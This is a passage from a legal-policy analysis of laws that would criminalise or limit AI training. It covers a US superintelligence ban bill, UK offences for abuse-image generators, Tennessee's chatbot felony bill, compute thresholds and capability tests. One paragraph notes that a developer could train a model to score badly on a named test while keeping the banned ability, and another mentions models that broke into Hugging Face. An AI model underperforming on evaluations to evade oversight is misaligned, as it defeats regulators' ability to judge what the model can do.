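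The sponsors also argue that the bill would merely make AI companies keep their own promises. Sanders's office says that in 2025 Meta promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The office said on 3 September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. The bill would also change who decides whether the conditions for stopping have been met. A company now decides that for its own pledge, and can change its mind, but under the bill a prosecutor and a jury would decide, perhaps years later.

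### Supporters and critics

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected to taking that gamble. Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz, a software engineer who made clear that these were his personal views, thought that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The endorsements show that some people who build these systems would accept a law that might end their own projects and put their managers in prison, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

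Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He was responding to the bill's announcement, before its sponsors published the full text.

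Some parts of the bill would prevent more of that benefit than others. A medical model trained with 10^24 operations could continue through the pause, provided it had none of the six traits. The permanent ban on superintelligence would prevent no benefit until someone was able to build it, although the loss might then be very large. Castro's objection is strongest for the six traits, because restricting systems that have them would block benefits along with risks. A system that greatly speeds up AI research may well speed up other research too, and the same skill that lets a model break into a computer helps engineers find and repair the weakness.

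More fundamentally, Schlangen thinks it is wrong to ban systems for what they could do when they have not yet harmed anyone. Supporters answer, as Aguirre did when arguing for early action, that a law may come too late if lawmakers wait for the harm. Schlangen's complaint about the drafting does not depend on this dispute, because someone who wants superintelligence banned can still want the list of traits to be clear enough for a company to know whether its present model is legal.

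### Prospects

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. The bill still lacked a majority, as Republicans controlled both chambers when Sanders and Casar introduced it. The law firm Pinsent Masons had already judged it unlikely to advance because it conflicted with the agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican Party. The bill was still before Congress in November 2026. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

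Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders and Casar wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party won the House and Senate in the November elections. The bill may also have some support on the right. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, have both opposed data centres. ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

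In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar later proposed that the new Congress pass a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems. He said that some Republicans might support it. Such a bill could leave out the new department and the disputed definition of superintelligence. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Schlangen, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, so the smaller bill would still need to specify how much help from AI is too much.

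## Is it already a crime to make some AI models?

It is already a crime in England and Wales to make an AI model for certain harmful purposes. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence there to make a tool for producing fake intimate images. Parliament has also passed a similar offence for tools that produce child sexual abuse images. American legislators have proposed broader crimes but have not enacted them. None of these laws or proposals sets a minimum model size, so they could apply to a model that one person trained at home.

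### Tools for making abuse images

British law already punished people who made or possessed child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not forbid the models that produce them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders took advantage of this by fine-tuning ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then selling the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found one webpage with links to models of 128 named victims.

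The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" these images. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a file of weights and a website that runs the model for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly ignored it is also guilty.

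People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Someone who received one without asking for it, and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, also has a defence to possession. The maker has neither defence. The prosecution must still show that the maker built or adapted the thing "for use for" creating abuse images, but the Act does not specify whether this means the maker's own purpose or the purpose an outsider would infer. English courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly rules that out, which supports the first reading.

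There are also defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the regulator Ofcom. Websites that store users' files, such as Hugging Face, are not guilty if they did not know about a generator and promptly removed it once they found out. Safety testing is harder to accommodate, because a company that deliberately obtains one of these models to study it knows what it possesses. The factsheet describes a separate power for ministers to let suitable organisations do this testing.

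The offence became law when the Act received Royal Assent, on 29 April 2026 according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). But no one can be prosecuted under it until ministers make a further order, and in late August the official text of the Act still marked it as "prospective", or not yet in force.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That statement does not bind a court, but the wording of the offence supports it. Suppose a company trains a general image model on billions of pictures from the web, and a user later finds a prompt that makes it produce abuse images. The company did not make the model for that use. A man who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on abuse images has adapted the model for that use, even if the work took one evening and changed the weights only slightly. To prove this, investigators would look at his training images, advertisements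 and messages to buyers, and would not need to count how many operations the training took.

### A test that does not depend on the maker's intentions

The offence already in force, under another section of the Act, goes further in one respect. A person may not make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", fakes that appear to show a real person in an intimate state. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused was doing this. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not an offence.

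An app called a "photo editor" could therefore be illegal if its default function were to undress people in photographs, whatever its maker claimed to have intended. The maker would have a defence if he could prove he took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the app to make such images without the subject's consent. Those steps might include blocking certain requests and filtering the training data.

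A developer of a general image model faces less legal risk, since a reasonable person would normally think the model was made for all kinds of pictures. But if most customers used it to make fake nudes, and the developer knew this and advertised to them, a jury could decide that making fake nudes had become the model's purpose. The offence might then apply to the developer's next version, or to continued supply of the old one.

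### Tennessee's felony for training companions

Legislators in Tennessee proposed a much harsher law aimed at chatbots. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), which Senator Becky Massey filed in December 2025, would have made it an offence to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things:

- encourage or support suicide
- encourage or support criminal homicide
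- provide emotional support
- develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as a companion
- act as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional, or give information as if it were one
- behave so much like a person that a user would feel able to form a friendship with it
- encourage users to isolate themselves from family, friends or carers, or to hand over sensitive information
- simulate a human being in appearance, voice or other mannerisms

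Each would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee Statutes* (2026) lists the punishment as 15 to 60 years in prison and a possible fine of up to $50,000. For Range I offenders, mainly people with little or no criminal record, Counsel Stack's *Sentence ranges* (2026) lists 15 to 25 years. Prosecutors would not have had to show that the chatbot harmed anyone, or even that anyone had used it. Victims could also have sued for their losses or claimed a fixed $150,000, and a court could have ordered the developer to retrain the model.

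Under the list, training a model to comfort callers to a suicide helpline would have been the same class of felony as training one to encourage suicide. The National Law Review objected that the ban on simulating a human being would criminalise central features of almost every major chatbot. That is a fair reading, because developers deliberately train chatbots to converse much as people do.

The drafters tried to exclude some harmless products, including customer-service bots, video game characters and simple voice assistants. But they put these exceptions in the definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot", while the offence concerned training "artificial intelligence", a wider term. A customer-service bot could therefore fall outside the definition of a chatbot and still count as artificial intelligence. A court might have tried to give the exceptions some effect, but companies could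 not have been sure that it would.

It was also unclear what a developer had to know or intend to commit the crime. An engineer who trains a model on friendly conversations knows that it will sound friendly, but may not know that a lonely user will treat it as a companion. The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, notes in its *Research Plan* (2026) that even developers do not always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt. Yet the plan describes the proposed crime as training an AI "in such a way as might cause" harm. This wording is much broader than knowingly training an AI to do something harmful, and would cover many developers who had no such aim.

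The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill with amendments in March 2026, by 7 votes to 0. According to LegiList's *SB 1493*, the Senate replaced the felony with an advisory council on AI on 23 April, and the House replaced the council with a study by TACIR the same day. FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation, records that the Senate accepted the House version by 26 votes to 4 and that the governor signed it on 22 May. TACIR's report is due by 31 January 2027.

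Tennessee did enact a much narrower chatbot law that year, which forbids presenting an AI system to the public as a qualified mental health professional. The law blog Healthcare Law Insights called it "more measured" because it deals with the conduct that is clearly harmful and easiest to define. A developer can check an advertisement for a false claim far more easily than it can predict whether users will befriend its model.

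### Hawley's bill and models from China

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), focuses on where technology comes from and who helps to develop it. The bill would ban trade in AI technology and joint research with China, along with some investments. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* presents it as a response to DeepSeek, the low-cost Chinese model that had just alarmed American investors.

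The bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years does not apply to its ban on research. An American who intentionally developed AI in China, or with a Chinese university or company, would face a fine of up to $1 million, and a company would face up to $100 million. Both would lose federal contracts and grants. A foreign citizen convicted of the offence could also be deported, because the bill adds it to the aggravated felonies in immigration law. The ban has no exception for safety research, so an American who wrote a paper with a university in Beijing on how to prevent accidents would break it.

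The 20-year maximum sentence comes from existing export law, which the bill would apply to anyone who "willfully" imports AI technology from China or exports it there. To show that someone acted "willfully" under American criminal law, prosecutors must usually prove that the accused knew the conduct was illegal. The bill's ban on certain Chinese investments uses the penalties in a sanctions law, which has the same maximum.

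An American who knew about the import ban and downloaded DeepSeek's weights after it began could therefore risk prison. The bill does not state whether a download counts as importation, though its definition of technology includes software. It does not ban possession, so someone who downloaded the weights a day before the ban began could apparently keep them.

The definitions are very broad. They cover any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and AI includes any software that uses computation to make or assist decisions. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet program. The drafting is also careless. The investment ban refers to a "Chinese entity of concern" but relies on a section that defines only an "entity of concern". A court would probably accept the obvious meaning, though a criminal defendant could argue that they should not be punished because of a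 drafting mistake.

A model's origin is usually easier to prove than its purpose, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. A model from Hangzhou and one from Ohio would have different legal status even if they had the same abilities. The bill also has no rule for deciding whether a Chinese model is still Chinese if an American company acquires it before the ban and fine-tunes it for another month.

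In July 2026 LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still listed the bill as before the Senate Judiciary Committee, without amendments. The bill belongs to the same Congress as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so it would also lapse in January 2027.

### Europe's fines for selling and using AI

The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices but does not make training a crime. Companies may not sell, put into service or use AI for purposes such as social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, or recognising workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

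A company could therefore train a model to recognise workers' emotions and test it in a laboratory without violating these bans. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The company would break the law when it sold the system to an employer for use on staff. Under the British approach, the engineer could have committed an offence as soon as they finished adapting the model.

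The European bans do not always depend on the company's purpose. The ban on manipulative AI covers some techniques that have either "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. But it applies only once the system is on the market or in use, so it does not address fears about what a model might do while its developer is still testing it.

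### Could a purpose test cover a general-purpose model?

In the earlier example, the company's engineers wanted their 70-billion-parameter model to write and correct code, but the same skill turned out to let it break into computers. If a legislature copied the British wording and made it a crime to make a model "for use for" hacking, a prosecutor would have little chance of convicting them. Tennessee's wording would help the prosecutor only if the engineers knew what their training would produce.

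Suppose the developers discovered the ability halfway through the run and continued. They would know that further training might improve it, but they could still say that they were training the model to write code. It is unclear whether "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" covers a side effect that the developer foresees but does not want. A legislature could punish them by using different words, such as "knowingly cause a model to acquire" the ability, but that would define the crime by what the model can do.

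A law could also punish carelessness. LegiList's *SB 1815* describes a separate Tennessee bill that would have made it a felony, in certain circumstances, to own an AI system that encouraged a suicide, if the owner should have known that it could do so and negligently gave the victim access. The bill would have covered behaviour the owner didn't intend, but only after someone had died or attempted suicide. The Senate removed the felony from the bill in March 2026.

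A legislature could also adapt the reasonable-person test for fake intimate images. It might forbid training that a reasonable person would consider likely to produce a dangerous ability, unless the developer took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Some useful precautions are well known for image generators, but there is no agreement on which would be enough for superintelligence, so a jury would have to choose between rival experts. The defence would also protect a company that did everything experts recommended and still built something it could not control.

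A purpose test might work better against companies that openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, since prosecutors could use those statements as evidence. But a company could easily avoid the test by calling its goal a better office assistant while training the same model, because pre-training gives a model its harmless and dangerous abilities together. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids this problem by relying on computation and capability instead of purpose.

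Defining an offence by purpose is more useful for changes people make to a model after it is trained. Someone might download a published model and fine-tune it to help design biological weapons. A compute cap of 10^25 operations would not cover this if the model's total computation stayed below the cap, but an offence of adapting a model for that use would.

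## How could a law define the forbidden training run?

A criminal law could not identify a dangerous general-purpose model by its developer's purpose, so it would have to define the forbidden training run by its size, the abilities of the model it produces, or both. Supporters of a ban are worried about abilities, but size is much easier to measure, and several laws already impose duties based on it.

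### Thresholds already in law

The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, a general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. The developer can avoid the extra duties by persuading the Commission that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also impose them on a model below the threshold that is just as capable.

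California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. Anyone who releases a model above the threshold must publish a report on it and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

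The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer may not develop or operate such a model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is close to a licence, but the developer only has to file the statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

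None of these laws threatens anyone with prison for training. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a federal investment rule that goes further. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. The sanctions statute behind the rule punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison. An American investor could therefore already go to prison for an investment that is illegal because of the size of a training run, although the engineer who carried out the run would have committed no crime under the rule.

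Lawyers generally want thresholds to do less than this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them as a filter to pick out models for closer examination, because size is a poor measure of danger. Researchers once changed the settings of MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery model, so that it looked for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. A huge weather model may be harmless, yet still exceed the threshold. Its developer would have to do some paperwork if the threshold were a filter, but could go to prison if it were a criminal cap.

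A criminal law could not simply copy the European presumption either, because American courts do not let a legislature presume an element of a crime and leave the accused to disprove it. The legislature could avoid this by banning every training run above the cap, but that would also outlaw harmless models. It could exempt specialised models, as California does by covering only models with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks. Those criteria are less exact than a number, and the developer of a large biology model that also answers questions in English might not know whether they apply.

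### What counts towards the total?

A cap must also define an operation. Pinsent Masons quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers usually store decimals. An "assignment" could include copying a number, which engineers do not count as an operation. The definition leaves out arithmetic on whole numbers, which California and New York include. These details matter more in a criminal law, because American courts resolve serious ambiguity in such laws in favour of the accused.

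The standard formula (six operations per parameter per token) needs a similar clarification. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them on each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^24 operations if it counts only the parameters in use, which is below a cap of 10^25, but 9 × 10^25 if it counts all of them. The smaller figure is correct, but a statute that mentioned only "parameters" could be read as requiring the larger.

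Fine-tuning raises the question of whose operations to add together. California's and New York's laws add a developer's later changes to the original run, but are unclear about changes made by a second company. The European Commission treats the second company as the provider of a model only if its changes use more than a third of the original computation. That rule works for regulation, but it would leave a gap in a criminal cap. Suppose one company publishes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and two others in turn each add 2 × 10^24. Neither addition reaches a third of the original, yet the total is now 1.03 × 10^25.

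California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. With a fixed threshold, a company needs to count only its own operations. But a criminal law with such a threshold would let several companies build a very large model in stages, each staying below the limit. The law could instead hold the last company responsible for the total, provided it knew about the earlier work.

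Whether a reinforcement learning run is legal can depend on which steps the law counts. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model next trains it on 7 trillion tokens of the model's own answers. At six operations per parameter per token, the total rises to 9.2 × 10^24, which is within the legal limit, but the fuller count of ten described earlier brings it to 1.12 × 10^25, which is over. The European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate the answers, but not to train any separate model that scores them.

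The guidelines treat other synthetic data (text or images that a model produces for training) in a similar way. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. For samples of equal length and models of equal size, the total is 260 operations per parameter, compared with 60 for training on the ten alone. But companies need not count the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. A company could exploit this by generating a large data set, publishing it and then training on it. A criminal law would therefore have to count the computation behind data that the developer or its partners had made, even if they later published the data.

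In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that this can give the student powerful abilities for a fraction of the computation. The European guidelines do not count the teacher's training. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's original law covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition no longer mentions them.

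If the law doesn't count the operations used to train a teacher model, a company can copy much of a forbidden model's ability into a permitted one. Counting them would be worse for ordinary developers, because the web is full of text that large models have written. Anyone who trained on a few pages of it might add more than 10^25 operations to their total without knowing. A separate offence of deliberately distilling a forbidden model would address the copying more fairly.

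If a company trains three networks with 4 × 10^24 operations each and averages their weights, the European guidelines add the runs together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. But the company could instead keep the networks separate and send each question to whichever is best at answering it. A cap on each model would not cover this. A cap on each system might, but it could also penalise a company for offering several ordinary models in one app.

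Finally, a developer can improve results by spending more computation when people use the model, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. A training cap does not count this extra computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. At those rates, the 70-billion-parameter model could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. The article suggests a lower threshold as a safety margin, but in a criminal law, a lower threshold would expose more harmless research to prosecution.

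### How quickly would a fixed cap go out of date?

As Aguirre admitted, better algorithms would make even a perfectly measured cap less effective over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that once took C operations takes C / g^t after t years. After three years, a result that once took 10^25 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^23 if g is 3 (10^25 / 27), or about 4.6 × 10^22 if g is 6 (10^25 / 216).

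Published estimates of how quickly training algorithms improve vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

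| Time for the required computation to halve | Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 |

After three years, the highest figure in the table is about 25 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predicted text, using data that ended in 2023. The computation needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. The estimates also leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning and from computation used when a model runs.

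Lowering the cap to keep pace would soon affect much smaller developers. If the cap were cut to a third of its level each year, the 70-billion-parameter run would become illegal after about five months. If it were cut to a sixth each year, then after three years 100 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach it in 11 days. Many universities and start-ups could do that. If the regulator left the cap unchanged, the same 100 chips could legally train a model that once required a cluster of thousands.

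Some researchers would avoid these adjustments by setting the cap in "effective compute", for instance 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. But experts have not agreed on how to calculate it, and because two of them could reach different totals for the same run in good faith, it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence.

### Could a regulator lower the cap?

The EU and California have different procedures for updating their thresholds. The European Commission must change the EU's threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definition each year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let an agency set the threshold from 2027.

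If exceeding the threshold is a crime, an agency that changes the threshold also changes who can go to prison. The US Supreme Court has allowed this within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the list of banned substances, which made producing them a crime. He first had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider specified factors and give 30 days' notice. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give an agency more precise instructions for crimes than for ordinary regulations. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it kept its general test, which requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but some justices would prefer a stricter test.

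A law modelled on the drug statute would probably survive a court challenge. Under it, Congress would set the first cap, state which dangers justify lowering it, and require evidence and public notice. A power to ban "any training the department considers unsafe" would be much more vulnerable.

German law is stricter about who may define a crime. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal penalty in a law on beef labelling because parliament had let a ministry decide which breaches of European rules would be crimes. A German ban would therefore need a numerical threshold, or at least firm limits on changing it, in the statute itself.

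The Constitution forbids punishing someone for a run that was legal when it took place, but it gives less protection to a run still in progress when the law changes. Suppose the cap falls to 3.3 × 10^24 on day ten of the 70-billion-parameter company's 15-day run. The company has already used 4.2 × 10^24, so it might commit an offence by continuing. If the law also bans possession, keeping the weights might be a crime. An exemption for existing models and runs would solve this, but companies would then hurry to start runs before the new cap took effect.

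*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. This is reasonable for a reporting duty but risky for a crime, because a mistake in the new rule could lead to arrests before anyone could correct it.

Congress could instead write a falling cap into the statute, for example 10^25 operations in 2027, 3.3 × 10^24 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^24 in 2029. Everyone would know the limits in advance, and no agency would define a crime. But if efficiency improved sixfold each year instead of threefold, the 2029 cap would be four times too high to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

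### Could a court test what a model can do?

A definition based on ability would not need these updates, and it could cover a small model that is unusually dangerous. But it would need a test, and no standard one exists. Test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which raises its score, and small changes to the wording of a question can change the model's answer.

Whether a model is legal can also depend on how it is tested. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing each of a set of hacking tasks, and the law forbids any model that completes 80 per cent of them. The model would score about 30 per cent and be legal if it had one attempt at each task, but with five independent attempts it would complete about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7^5) and be illegal. The statute would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the time and the computation allowed. If it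 compared models with human beings, it would also have to specify which people.

Legislators could forbid either a certain score on a named test or the ability it is meant to measure. A score is definite, but a developer could train a model to do badly on that test while keeping the ability. Forbidding the ability would stop developers from avoiding the ban this way, but it would be harder to establish whether a model has the ability. If a model completes 82 of 100 sample tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 or 8 points either way, so its true success rate could easily be below 80 per cent.

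It is also unclear who should run the test. A company knows its model best but has an interest in the result. Government examiners or an independent laboratory would be more credible if they had full access to the model. They would probably keep the questions secret to stop companies training on them, but then a company could not check in advance whether its model would pass. Publishing the method, the pass mark and sample questions would reduce this unfairness.

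Testing is also better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. A prosecutor with a recording of a model breaking into a bank's computers has good evidence of what it can do. A developer who wants to obey the law has to show that no prompt, tool or further training would bring out the same ability, which nobody can do with certainty.

Before training begins, nobody can reliably predict which abilities a larger run will bring. A crime of "training a model that can hack" might therefore punish developers for an ability they didn't expect. California's legislature recognised the general problem when it told officials reviewing its definition to consider whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them. A definition based on the amount of computation meets that standard well, because companies plan that amount before a run.

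A fairer offence would begin when the developer learned of the ability and kept training. The company with the 84-day run could test its model every week and stop as soon as the model failed a test. But supporters of a ban who fear losing control during a single run would say that a weekly test could come too late. They have good reason to prefer a cap on computation, despite its flaws.

### The two methods in late 2026

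Some of these methods would ban Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while others would allow it. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The model would be illegal under a cap of 10^25 but legal under a cap of 10^26. It would probably be legal under a ban on superintelligence, since nobody seriously claims that it outperforms people in most domains. If training efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer could have trained an equally good model two years later with about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both caps.

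Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their leading commercial models. GPT-4 used about twice the 10^25 threshold in 2023, and the computation used to train notable models had been growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Even if that growth has slowed sharply, the best models of late 2026 are almost certainly above 10^25 operations. Many are probably above 10^26 too, but an outsider cannot confirm this for any particular model without the company's records.

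A capability definition gives a clear answer for some of the same models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face can evidently hack, so they would meet the hacking trait in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Whether they exceed human beings in "most domains" depends on which domains are counted. Suppose a model beats people in 50 of 60 subjects testable with short written questions, but in only 5 of another 60 that require weeks of work. It would count as a superintelligence if the list included only the first 60 subjects, but not if it included all 120, because it beats people in only 55 of them.

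### Would the definition give fair notice?

This uncertainty could make an American law void for vagueness. A criminal law must give people fair notice and give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years under a California law that required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it let each officer decide what was credible. "Most domains" has a similar weakness if officials can choose the domains after seeing the model.

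In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that imposed longer sentences on people with previous convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of the earlier crime, estimate its risk and decide how much risk was too much. The Court held that the combined uncertainty of these steps made the risk clause void, even though some crimes clearly fell within it.

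The bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would raise the same difficulty if it stood alone, because a jury would have to imagine future versions of a model and decide how likely superintelligence had to be. The six listed traits help, because a prosecutor has to prove a particular one. The Court in *Johnson* also said that judges can usually apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The government could argue that a jury would be assessing a real model, and a requirement that the accused knew of the model's abilities would strengthen that argument.

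European courts tolerate more vagueness. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment without a clear law, but a law can be clear enough even if people need a lawyer to understand it. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicinal products argued that the law defined them too vaguely. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, partly because professionals should take special care to find out what the law requires. An AI company with its own lawyers and engineers would struggle to excuse a failure to take advice. Still, the European guidelines on counting are not legally binding, so a criminal law should include the counting rules itself.

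The wording most likely to survive in both places would forbid knowingly training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations without a permit. A schedule to the law would define an operation and specify how to treat fine-tuning, generated data, distillation and merged models. The law could also cover a run from its first day by borrowing California's definition of a developer, which includes anyone who has started training and intends to exceed the threshold.

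Capability tests would then help officials decide whether to grant a permit or order a company to stop. Ignoring a written order would be a separate crime, and the company would know from the order exactly what it had to do. Officials could also issue an order for a model below the cap if the law let them test smaller models when they had evidence of danger. This would cover a small but dangerous model only after someone had noticed it, but officials would not have to treat every small laboratory as a suspect.

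## Who would be guilty, and what would a prosecutor have to prove?

People can exceed a computation cap by accident, however precisely the law defines it. Suppose a law makes it a crime to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations without a permit, and a start-up plans to use 8 × 10^24. The company rents 10,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for 19 days, and volunteers contribute a little computation from their home computers. On day 19 the model is still improving, so an engineer extends the run by six days. The run passes the cap on day 24 and finishes at about 1.07 × 10^25 operations.

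A prosecutor could prove the total from the company's logs, but would find it harder to prove what the chief executive, the engineer, the cloud provider and the volunteers knew or suspected. Whether each of them is guilty depends on how much knowledge the law requires.

### Five levels of guilt

American lawyers usually describe the mental element with four levels from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Strict liability adds a fifth. The engineer would be guilty at each level in these circumstances:

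- **Purpose:** she wants the run to pass 10^25, perhaps to beat a rival's model.
- **Knowledge:** she is practically certain that it will pass, whether or not she wants it to.
- **Recklessness:** she realises there is a substantial risk of passing the cap, has no good reason to take it, and extends the run anyway.
- **Negligence:** she never thinks about the cap, but a reasonable engineer would have.
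- **Strict liability:** the run passes the cap, even if a faulty meter told her that it hadn't.

The plan used four-fifths of the cap, so extending it by more than a quarter would exceed the cap, and she extended it by nearly a third. That shows she was careless. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would also need evidence that she had thought of the risk, such as a message to a colleague.

Legislators have also used recklessness as a dividing line outside criminal law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bill Cunningham, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A negligent developer who published both could therefore escape liability even after a disaster, so it would be odd to imprison the same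 developer for a counting error that hurt nobody.

### Which facts must the accused know?

A criminal law might not specify what state of mind a prosecutor must prove. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) is a leading case on how American judges handle that omission. Federal agents found an AR-15 rifle in Staples's home. Someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, and the rifle fired automatically in the agents' tests. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to 10 years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it, but the trial judge told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew it could.

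The Supreme Court reversed Staples's conviction. Although the statute didn't mention knowledge, the prosecution had to prove that he knew about the feature that made his rifle a machine gun. About half of American homes contained a gun, so owning one would not warn people that they might be committing a serious crime. The Court compared Staples to a driver whose car begins to exceed emissions limits between inspections without his knowledge. It also thought that a long prison sentence made it less likely that Congress had meant to punish innocent mistakes.

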